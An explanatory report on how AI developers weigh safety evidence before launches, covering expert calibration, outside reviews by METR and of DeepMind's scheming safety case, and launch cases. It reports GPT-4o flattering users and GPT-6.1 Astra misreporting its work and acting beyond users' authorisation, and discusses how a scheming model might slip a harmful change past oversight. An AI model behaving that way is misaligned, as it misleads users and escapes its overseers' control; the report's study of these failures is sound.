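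People's answers also depend on how they interpret the question. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Both answers can be true, since someone may use AI to build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand but wasn't much needed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

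Logs of people's work avoid only some of these problems. METR (2026) tried using an AI model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 coding sessions would have taken without AI. The estimates suggested that the tasks would have taken the seven staff members between about 1.5 and 13 times as long, but the researcher believed that their true gain in productivity was substantially lower.

### Misjudging AI progress in both directions

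In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's benchmark scores, meanwhile, had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, because people had given them with little effort in informal polls.

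The gap between 12 and 1.9 does not prove that the staff exaggerated, because the first figure is for a person's output and the second is for a company's progress. Anthropic estimates that a 40-fold gain in output doubles the pace of progress. By the same rough conversion as before, a twelvefold gain would raise the pace to about 1.6 times the historical rate. That is close to METR's 1.9, given that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

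Some well-informed people's estimates had been too low. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company therefore cannot correct its staff's estimates by assuming that people always overrate AI.

Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake when ruling out a risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can only partly check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic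 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence instead of Anthropic's.

### Scoring experts before relying on them

Some people are better calibrated than others, so a company can test its experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed it at Delft University of Technology.

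The organiser first writes questions whose answers the experts do not know but the organiser knows or soon will. Heron's developer might ask how many of 40 hacking tasks the model will complete in Thursday's test, or how many hours a red team will need to get past a filter. Every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for each question. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, 50% below the middle one and 95% below the high one.

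Over 20 such questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one answer fall below her low value, nine between her low and middle values, nine between her middle and high values, and one above her high value. Suppose the counts for one engineer, Tom, are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For Tom, it is about 0.006.

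Anyone could avoid such a score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, Tom's weight would be zero, however senior he was. The organiser then asks the experts the questions that matter and combines their answers using the weights.

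In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 earlier studies, using some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. The weighted answers beat a simple average in 26 studies on a measure that combined calibration and narrowness. They did better because their ranges were much narrower, but the simple average was somewhat better calibrated on the questions used for checking. The weighted answers' poorer calibration is a drawback for a safety decision, where a range that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide. Cooke was testing his own method, though he and Colson reported this weakness.

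The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) requires less preparation. Experts research a question, then privately give their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ. This often reveals that people have understood the question differently, as several of Anthropic's survey respondents had. Everyone then gives a second estimate privately, so nobody has to agree in public or contradict a manager, and the facilitator averages these estimates.

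Victoria Hemming and colleagues tried the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages almost always beat individual members, and discussion improved the estimates further. This supports holding a discussion between two rounds of private estimates, but not the more usual practice of talking first and then asking whether anyone objects.

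Both methods work best on questions that resemble ones with known answers, but no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind developers worry about. An engineer who predicts Thursday's test scores well may have no special insight into whether a terrorist group could use Heron. Experts are also very poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution, according to Bishop and colleagues, and an organiser cannot tell from a score on 20 questions whether someone's "1 in 10,000" is accurate. To check that, the organiser would need about 30,000 forecasts of that kind, none of which came true.

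A developer can still use these methods for the parts of the argument it can check, such as how long a filter will hold or how much a model will improve with better tools. METR recommends that AI companies define more carefully what they are measuring and ask managers or productivity researchers about the gains, since they may judge them more soberly than the people using the AI tools.

### When another check is worth the delay

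A developer that remains unsure can run another check before it launches. Whether this is worthwhile depends on six quantities. Let p be the probability that Heron has a serious fault, d the probability that the check detects the fault if it exists, and L the loss that the developer avoids by finding it. The check costs C in delay. If there is no fault, the check raises a false alarm with probability f, which leads to a needless hold costing H. The check is worth running if

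p·d·L > C + (1 − p)·f·H

As an invented example, suppose the check would catch half of all serious faults, and catching one would avoid a loss of $1 billion. Suppose also that the delay costs $4 million, and that one in ten checks on a sound model leads to a needless hold costing $30 million.

| Probability of a serious fault | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 7.0 | −6.5 |
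| 1% | 5 | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| 2% | 10 | 6.9 | +3.1 |
| 40% | 200 | 5.8 | +194.2 |

The check is worth running at 2% but not at 1%, and the break-even point is about 1.4%. If the developer's staff can only answer "<50%", as in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, their answer would be the same for all four rows.

Suppose the head of safety says, more precisely, that she is 95% confident that the chance of a fault is at most 1 in 10,000. The check could still be worthwhile because of her remaining 5% doubt. In the worst case, a fault is certain if she is wrong, so the overall chance of a fault is about 5%. At that chance the check is worth 25 and costs less than 7. The chief executive can skip it only if he has some reason to think that, if she is wrong, a fault is much less likely than in the worst case.

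The result also depends heavily on d, the share of faults the check catches. If the same team rereads its own report, it may catch only one in twenty of the faults it missed. The probability of a fault would then have to exceed 13% before the check was worth running. The threshold is also 13% if the check catches half of all faults but the company counts only a tenth of the loss because the public would bear the rest. A company can therefore do the calculation correctly and still skip a check that society would want it to run.

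For a catastrophe, L is much larger. If it were 1,000 times as large and everything else stayed the same, the check would be worth running even if the chance of a fault were only about 1 in 70,000. Repeating a check becomes less valuable as clean results come in. With the original figures and a 2% chance of a fault, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.1%. That is below the 1.4% needed to justify the check, so running it again would not be worth the delay. A different check might be worth it if it could catch faults that the first one tends to miss.

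## Who reviews the judgement, and what the decision-maker must understand

A team that rereads its own report tends to miss the same faults twice, so a developer that wants a better check needs a different reviewer. Suppose the head of safety at Heron's developer can ask either a colleague from another team or an outside laboratory to look for flaws in the safety case. Whether the laboratory is more independent than the colleague depends on the terms it works under.

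The reporting line is the most obvious of these. Whoever sets a reviewer's pay or renews her contract can punish her for criticism, and a laboratory that earns most of its income from Heron's developer may be as cautious as any employee. Her access determines whether she can check the evidence or only the company's summary of it. She also needs enough time before the launch, because a flaw she finds afterwards may already have done harm. If she is free to publish, customers and regulators can learn that she disagrees. The power to stop the launch is strictly authority rather than independence, but a decision-maker can ignore a reviewer who lacks it.

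If a reviewer cannot stop a release, being free to publish can partly make up for it, because the company may have to publicly defend overruling them. A reviewer who can neither stop a release nor publish can only give advice.

### Critics inside the company

Employees usually have the best access, and they can object while the safety case is still a draft. But Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group ultimately answer to the executives whose decisions they examine.

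A company can strengthen its internal critics by showing their work to outsiders, because managers have more reason to answer an objection when they know an outsider will read it. In the 2025 pilot on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave METR the stress-testing team's unredacted draft review as well as the report.

Ordinary staff can also act as critics, although finding flaws in the risk report is not their job. Anthropic notes that employees who see the unredacted report can raise concerns if the public version hides too much. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

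Simple mistakes can remain in a report after internal review. Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a no in its February risk report, which had been through internal review. The public cannot tell whether the reviewers overlooked the mistake or the report's writers ignored their comments about it.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a scheming model could cause such harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

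Six outsiders reviewed this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on public documents. They first read the case and listed their concerns separately, so that they would not influence one another. Two of them then each checked the logic of one branch and criticised the other's work. The team tried to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from Leveson.

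The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. An exploratory paper may reasonably leave gaps that would be unacceptable in an argument for a launch. They also could not tell how widely the claim applied. DeepMind wrote that the case covered internal deployment, which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

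The reviewers' most damaging criticism concerned the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this premise that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. DeepMind said that threat modelling and examples supported the premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. They considered this closer to an "intuitive analogy" than to a claim backed by evidence.

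They also offered two counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the ordinary checks and reached a system that could do enormous damage, without anyone having to deceive a supervisor. A misaligned model that could get such a change accepted would not need exceptional stealth.

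DeepMind's case did not define severe harm, so how much these examples weaken it depends on the definition used. The reviewers set the threshold at $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. By that standard, CrowdStrike's update caused severe harm and Knight Capital's code did not. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harm as an incident that significantly harms humanity, so it could argue that neither qualifies. Both were also accidents, and a model trying to cause such a disaster would still have to find a change that would do it. But DeepMind's premise was that severe harm "cannot" happen under ordinary oversight, which a single case is enough to refute.

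The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly at the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would invalidate the case. Developers are trying to improve some of the tested abilities, such as situational awareness, because they make a model more useful.

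The review has limits. Robin Bloomfield, one of its writers, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied, so some of the shortcomings it lists are departures from the reviewers' preferred approach. The team also spent effort reconstructing material that DeepMind had not produced or had not published, such as an analysis of how the model might cause harm. They wrote that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for what was missing. They finished in April 2026, ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card and too late to affect the launch.

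DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its argument, some of its own doubts and the tests themselves, which made this criticism possible. The reviewers found the safety case unusually explicit compared with other public justifications for AI models, and they worried that criticising it might discourage other developers from publishing theirs. That worry is reasonable, because a company that publishes no safety case can look better than one that publishes a flawed case.

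### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR has had much more access to Anthropic. For its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR received private documents, including the company's internal review, results from its monitoring for faster AI progress and the staff survey questions. A small METR team could discuss them with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR received the documents on March 6, sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered its finished reviews on April 27. It published them on May 8, about three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

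In return, METR accepted a nondisclosure agreement and let Anthropic check the review before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review. It did neither, although METR had concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, which made a quiet veto harder because people would have asked what had happened to the review. An unused veto might still make reviewers soften their wording, unnoticed by outsiders, but METR's conclusion was blunt, so any such effect was probably small.

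Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report under similar terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was lighter, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto and did not use it.

METR (2026) separately reviewed the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. As in the review of automated research, METR based its confidence partly on the model's harmless record since release.

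Anthropic's current policy sets rules for a fuller external review. Reviewers must have experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and know how such evaluations can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the risk report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except for confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost.

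These are good terms, but the policy requires such a review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can also request a review, had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

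An outside opinion would be most valuable on whether a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's policy does not require one when the company decides that the model has not. Anthropic has so far arranged more outside review than its policy requires, so this gap matters mainly if the company becomes less willing to go beyond the policy.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR much wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

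| | METR's review of the February report | External review under Anthropic's policy | METR's access since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected private documents and answers to questions | The nearly complete risk report, and some answers to questions | Internal systems and staff, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Timing | Two months, after the model's release | 30 days, normally starting after executives have approved the report | No fixed schedule announced |
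| Publication | Anthropic could redact or veto | Free, apart from confidential information | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions |
| Power to stop a launch | None | None | None announced |

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a narrower task and still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also planned a middle tier, whose evaluators will see more and can publish without approval. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

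Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank examiner works for a government body with legal powers over the bank. Banks also do not choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. NDTV reports that experts have raised this as a concern about evaluators' independence.

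METR's first assessment under the wider access also showed that a reviewer can be free to publish its conclusion without being free to publish all its reasons. Anthropic had redacted so much that METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers at least know that evidence is missing, which they would not have known if Anthropic had vetoed material silently.

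An auditor compares a company's claims with a standard, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about safety that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Better access does not solve this problem. Until companies make such claims, an outside review is useful because the reviewers have different incentives, but it mostly adds a second expert opinion to the company's own.

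### Regulators and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

A government can give itself the power that METR lacks, but governments have often tested AI models only with the developers' consent. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes an early example from November 2024, when the American and British AI safety institutes published their tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes found that people could get the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The American institute tested the model under a voluntary agreement with Anthropic.

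Laws have since made some duties compulsory, but legislators borrowed heavily from the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Regulators who get both their rules and their evidence from a company will find it hard to disagree with it.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how review can fail even where the regulator has full power to refuse approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. It does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to specialists who work for the manufacturer but are supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA used to appoint Boeing's specialists individually, but from 2009 Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing's managers.

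The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down on the basis of a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The US House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the specialists meant to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

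In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee also obtained, 39% of the specialists who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. People whose careers depended on Boeing still carried out the formal check, and the FAA relied on them for its information.

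The engineers who design an aircraft understand it best, and American airlines had an excellent safety record for years under some form of delegation. Congress therefore kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020, but required the FAA to approve the individual specialists and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them. The reporting line was still a problem in February 2024, when an expert panel told the FAA that Boeing's reorganised system made retaliation possible through pay and furlough rankings.

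A government that wanted to certify AI models would face a similar shortage of expertise, and the developers' staff would be the obvious people to fill it. To keep the check independent, the government would need enough specialists of its own to rerun some of the tests and question the results. It would also have to ensure that the developer did not control the pay of anyone who signed on the government's behalf.

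### What the person who signs must understand

Even an excellent review achieves little if the chief executive does not understand its findings. Engineers once had to understand a system fairly well to write a coherent safety case for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) warns that this is no longer true, because teams work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent case that nobody involved really understands.

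The proposed Personal Understanding Statement is a small safety case that the decision-maker writes about his own understanding. Its main claim is that he understands enough to make this particular decision. He must support that claim for four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of deciding wrongly, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative. The last subject matters because someone can fully understand the case for a general release when he should have been considering a limited one.

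For each subject, he demonstrates five abilities. If Heron's chief executive were deciding whether to sell the model as a coding assistant, the tests might look like this:

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Explain | Tell a sceptical colleague, in his own words and without AI help, why Heron's failures on 20 practice networks support the launch |
| Reason | Identify the claims the case cannot do without, and trace each one to its evidence |
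| Predict | Say what would happen to the case if customers could leave Heron running overnight |
| Challenge | Find the mistake in a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI system |
| Revise | Say what narrower launch the evidence would support if the overnight tests went badly |

No chief executive can reconstruct every technical result, so the statement lets him defer to experts if he understands what their results contribute to the case and says why he trusts them. He also keeps a register of what he doesn't understand, noting for each entry how much of it he grasps and whether his decision depends on it. He might not know how Heron's content filter works internally, which is harmless if only its measured performance matters. But the launch does depend on whether the practice networks resemble real ones, so if he doesn't know that, he must find out, defer to someone for a stated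 reason, or hold off deciding.

Barrett and colleagues also ask the decision-maker to record and investigate any unease about the case. If the unease remains after the investigation, it becomes a defeater. This is sensible because executives might otherwise suppress the feeling or act on it without explanation.

The method has had two trials. In the main trial, four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy spent 12 weeks playing experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. The team hoped to build on DeepMind's safety case, but that case covered use inside Google and concerned only severe harm, which the team took to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

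The team limited the agent to product developers and added controls, but still lacked evidence that the controls would work. In the end, it replaced the decision to deploy with a decision on whether to invest in more controls and tests. It also found that preparing the statements made members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped write.

The second trial tested whether the method could cope with far greater uncertainty. The team applied it to the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. They sketched how someone would set out and check the understanding behind that argument, and identified some of its less well-supported parts. They also considered what a personal statement would involve. The exercise was much less detailed than the one for RobotCorp.

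Together, the trials showed that people can use the method to organise an argument and can devise tests of a decision-maker's understanding. But nobody took the tests, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has rehearsed it, or whether executives who pass make better decisions. The trials had no comparison team using an ordinary safety case, and the method's developer supported the team throughout. The team in the RobotCorp exercise also had too little real evidence to analyse the remaining risk.

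Deference could also weaken the method in a large company. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each person can give a good reason for trusting the next, but only the engineers understand the system. The proposal leaves open how to judge such a chain and who should mark the tests. One of the chief executive's subordinates would be a poor examiner, for the same reason that Boeing's managers should not have controlled the careers of the people certifying its aircraft. The register is easier to adopt, since before the next launch a chief executive could list what he does not understand and show the list to the board.

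## Launch decisions in which testers raised concerns

A chief executive who understands a safety case must still decide what to do when the tests look good but an experienced tester is uneasy. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It launched the update and withdrew it within days. Meta approved chatbot rules that it later disowned, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model. Comparing these four decisions requires knowing what the warning was, who gave it, what evidence there was against it, who made the decision and what happened afterwards.

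### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A week after the launch, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in unusual detail how the company had gone wrong. When OpenAI updates a model, its engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the engineers train the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

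A thumbs-down was a useful signal because it usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The combined model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

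OpenAI had four kinds of check. Automated tests measured the model's skill at maths, coding and conversation, and some aspects of its personality. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. Experts who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave talked to the new version, which staff called "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the model.

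The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update, but some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this work into a launch test.

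OpenAI says it chose between launching the update and holding it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the trial users had responded well. OpenAI does not name the person who decided. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

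The user trial deserved much less weight than it got. People who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, so a good result was about as likely for a sycophantic update as for a sound one. The thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the sycophancy were also among the measures OpenAI used to check for it. A larger trial would not have helped, because the additional users would have had the same tastes.

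The testers' unease was better evidence, but harder to act on. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. When they are uneasy, the chance of a fault rises from 10% to about 23%. A company that abandoned every update its testers felt uneasy about would mostly abandon sound ones. But a 23% chance of a serious fault easily justifies spending a few days finding out what is bothering them.

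OpenAI's account presents only the two extreme options. OpenAI could also have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that troubled them, and written a simple test of whether the new model agreed with users more than the old one did. Staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk, so getting this information would probably have taken little effort, which makes the launch an avoidable error. Requiring uneasy staff to prove their case before a launch is delayed is an old mistake, also made with the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

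This judgement relies partly on hindsight. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers feel that something is off about an update that then turns out well. If they say so about nearly every update, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI still concluded that it had made the wrong call and that the testers had noticed a problem its other tests missed.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

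OpenAI promised several changes to its process. It does not seem to have published a point-by-point account of whether it carried them out, so the evidence has to come from later launches.

| What OpenAI promised in May 2025 | Public evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Formally treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials look good | Good: OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception |
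| Test for sycophancy before launch | Partial: OpenAI reported progress on sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 |
| In some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it | Unclear |
| Give experts' hands-on impressions more weight in the final decision | Not visible from outside |
| Broaden the automated tests and improve the user trials | Partial: OpenAI now reports how candidly a model describes obstacles in its work |
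| Check more thoroughly whether models follow OpenAI's published principles of behaviour | Unclear |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Partial: OpenAI disclosed several regressions in GPT-6.2, but that was a major launch |

The GPT-5 system card lists minimising sycophancy among the model's significant advances. This suggests that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but does not establish that a bad result would stop a launch.

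OpenAI's first promise, to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", matters most because it would have changed the decision about GPT-4o. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will now hold a model back for deceiving users, but in that case it had test results. Outsiders have not yet seen it stop a launch on its testers' impressions alone when every measurement supported release.

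### Meta's rules for chatbots

OpenAI's testers could not say exactly what was wrong, but at Meta the problem was written down in an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters reported on in August 2025 (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Its rules ran to more than 200 pages and permitted a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist.

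Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, that such conversations should never have been allowed, and that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, but left some other passages Reuters had questioned unchanged and declined to share the revised document. Senator Markey complained in a letter published by his office that Meta had used the rules internally and revised them only once they became public.

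It is unclear whether the approvers overlooked the passages or accepted them. In such a long document, each department might have read only the parts that concerned it and assumed that someone else was checking the rest, as the three organisations behind the Nimrod safety case did. But the rules allowed a chatbot to compliment a child's looks and barred it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Somebody had evidently thought about where to draw the line, which makes a simple slip unlikely. Either way, the number of departments that signed gave no protection, because an additional signature helps only if the person signing might refuse.

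A mistake in such rules also does more damage than a mistake about one model, because staff apply the rules to every chatbot they build. And the rules have no launch date to prompt a last check.

Internal Meta documents that a New Mexico court made public in January 2026 suggest that some staff had objected to the product itself. The documents came from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), they indicate that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to Meta's AI companions, which safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that Zuckerberg did not want the chatbots to have explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee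 wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for these controls and met resistance from leaders of the generative AI group.

Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, was worried too. According to a longer copy of the Reuters report at LexisNexis, which quotes him, he feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for that.

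Meta disputes this account. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports that Stone called the state's portrayal inaccurate and said it relied on selective information. The state, Meta's opponent in a lawsuit, did choose which documents to cite. The documents also concern access to the companions, so they do not show that Zuckerberg knew about the passages in the 200-page rules.

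If the documents are accurate, Meta's leaders overrode a correct warning and could have avoided the error. The company also had a public warning in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots offered sexual role-play to users of all ages and included sexualised underage characters. That was four months before Reuters reported on the rules, and Meta still had not removed the passages.

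After editing the document, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide in January 2026 while it built versions for that age group (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*). It announced the pause in an update to an old blog post, days before the New Mexico trial was due to begin. The state won the case when a jury found that Meta's platform had violated consumer protection law, although the verdict was not specifically about chatbots (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification*).

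### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, it announced that it would not go ahead with its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Indian newspaper Mint, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

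Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at being honest with users about what it had and had not done, and at staying within what they had authorised. It was not always honest about its work, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain said in a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either.

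There was also real evidence in favour of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Users complain about "lazy" models that give up when a task becomes difficult, and it was less lazy than earlier models. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the user's instructions. A model that stops to ask about every step is tiresome to use, but one trained to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence may therefore have had the same cause as its fault. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

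OpenAI gave up a prominent launch occasion, but other pressures favoured holding the model back. The Hugging Face break-in was recent, and training of OpenAI's most capable models was paused. OpenAI and Anthropic were both publicly urging the industry to slow down. A release that led to another incident would have been especially embarrassing. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without these pressures.

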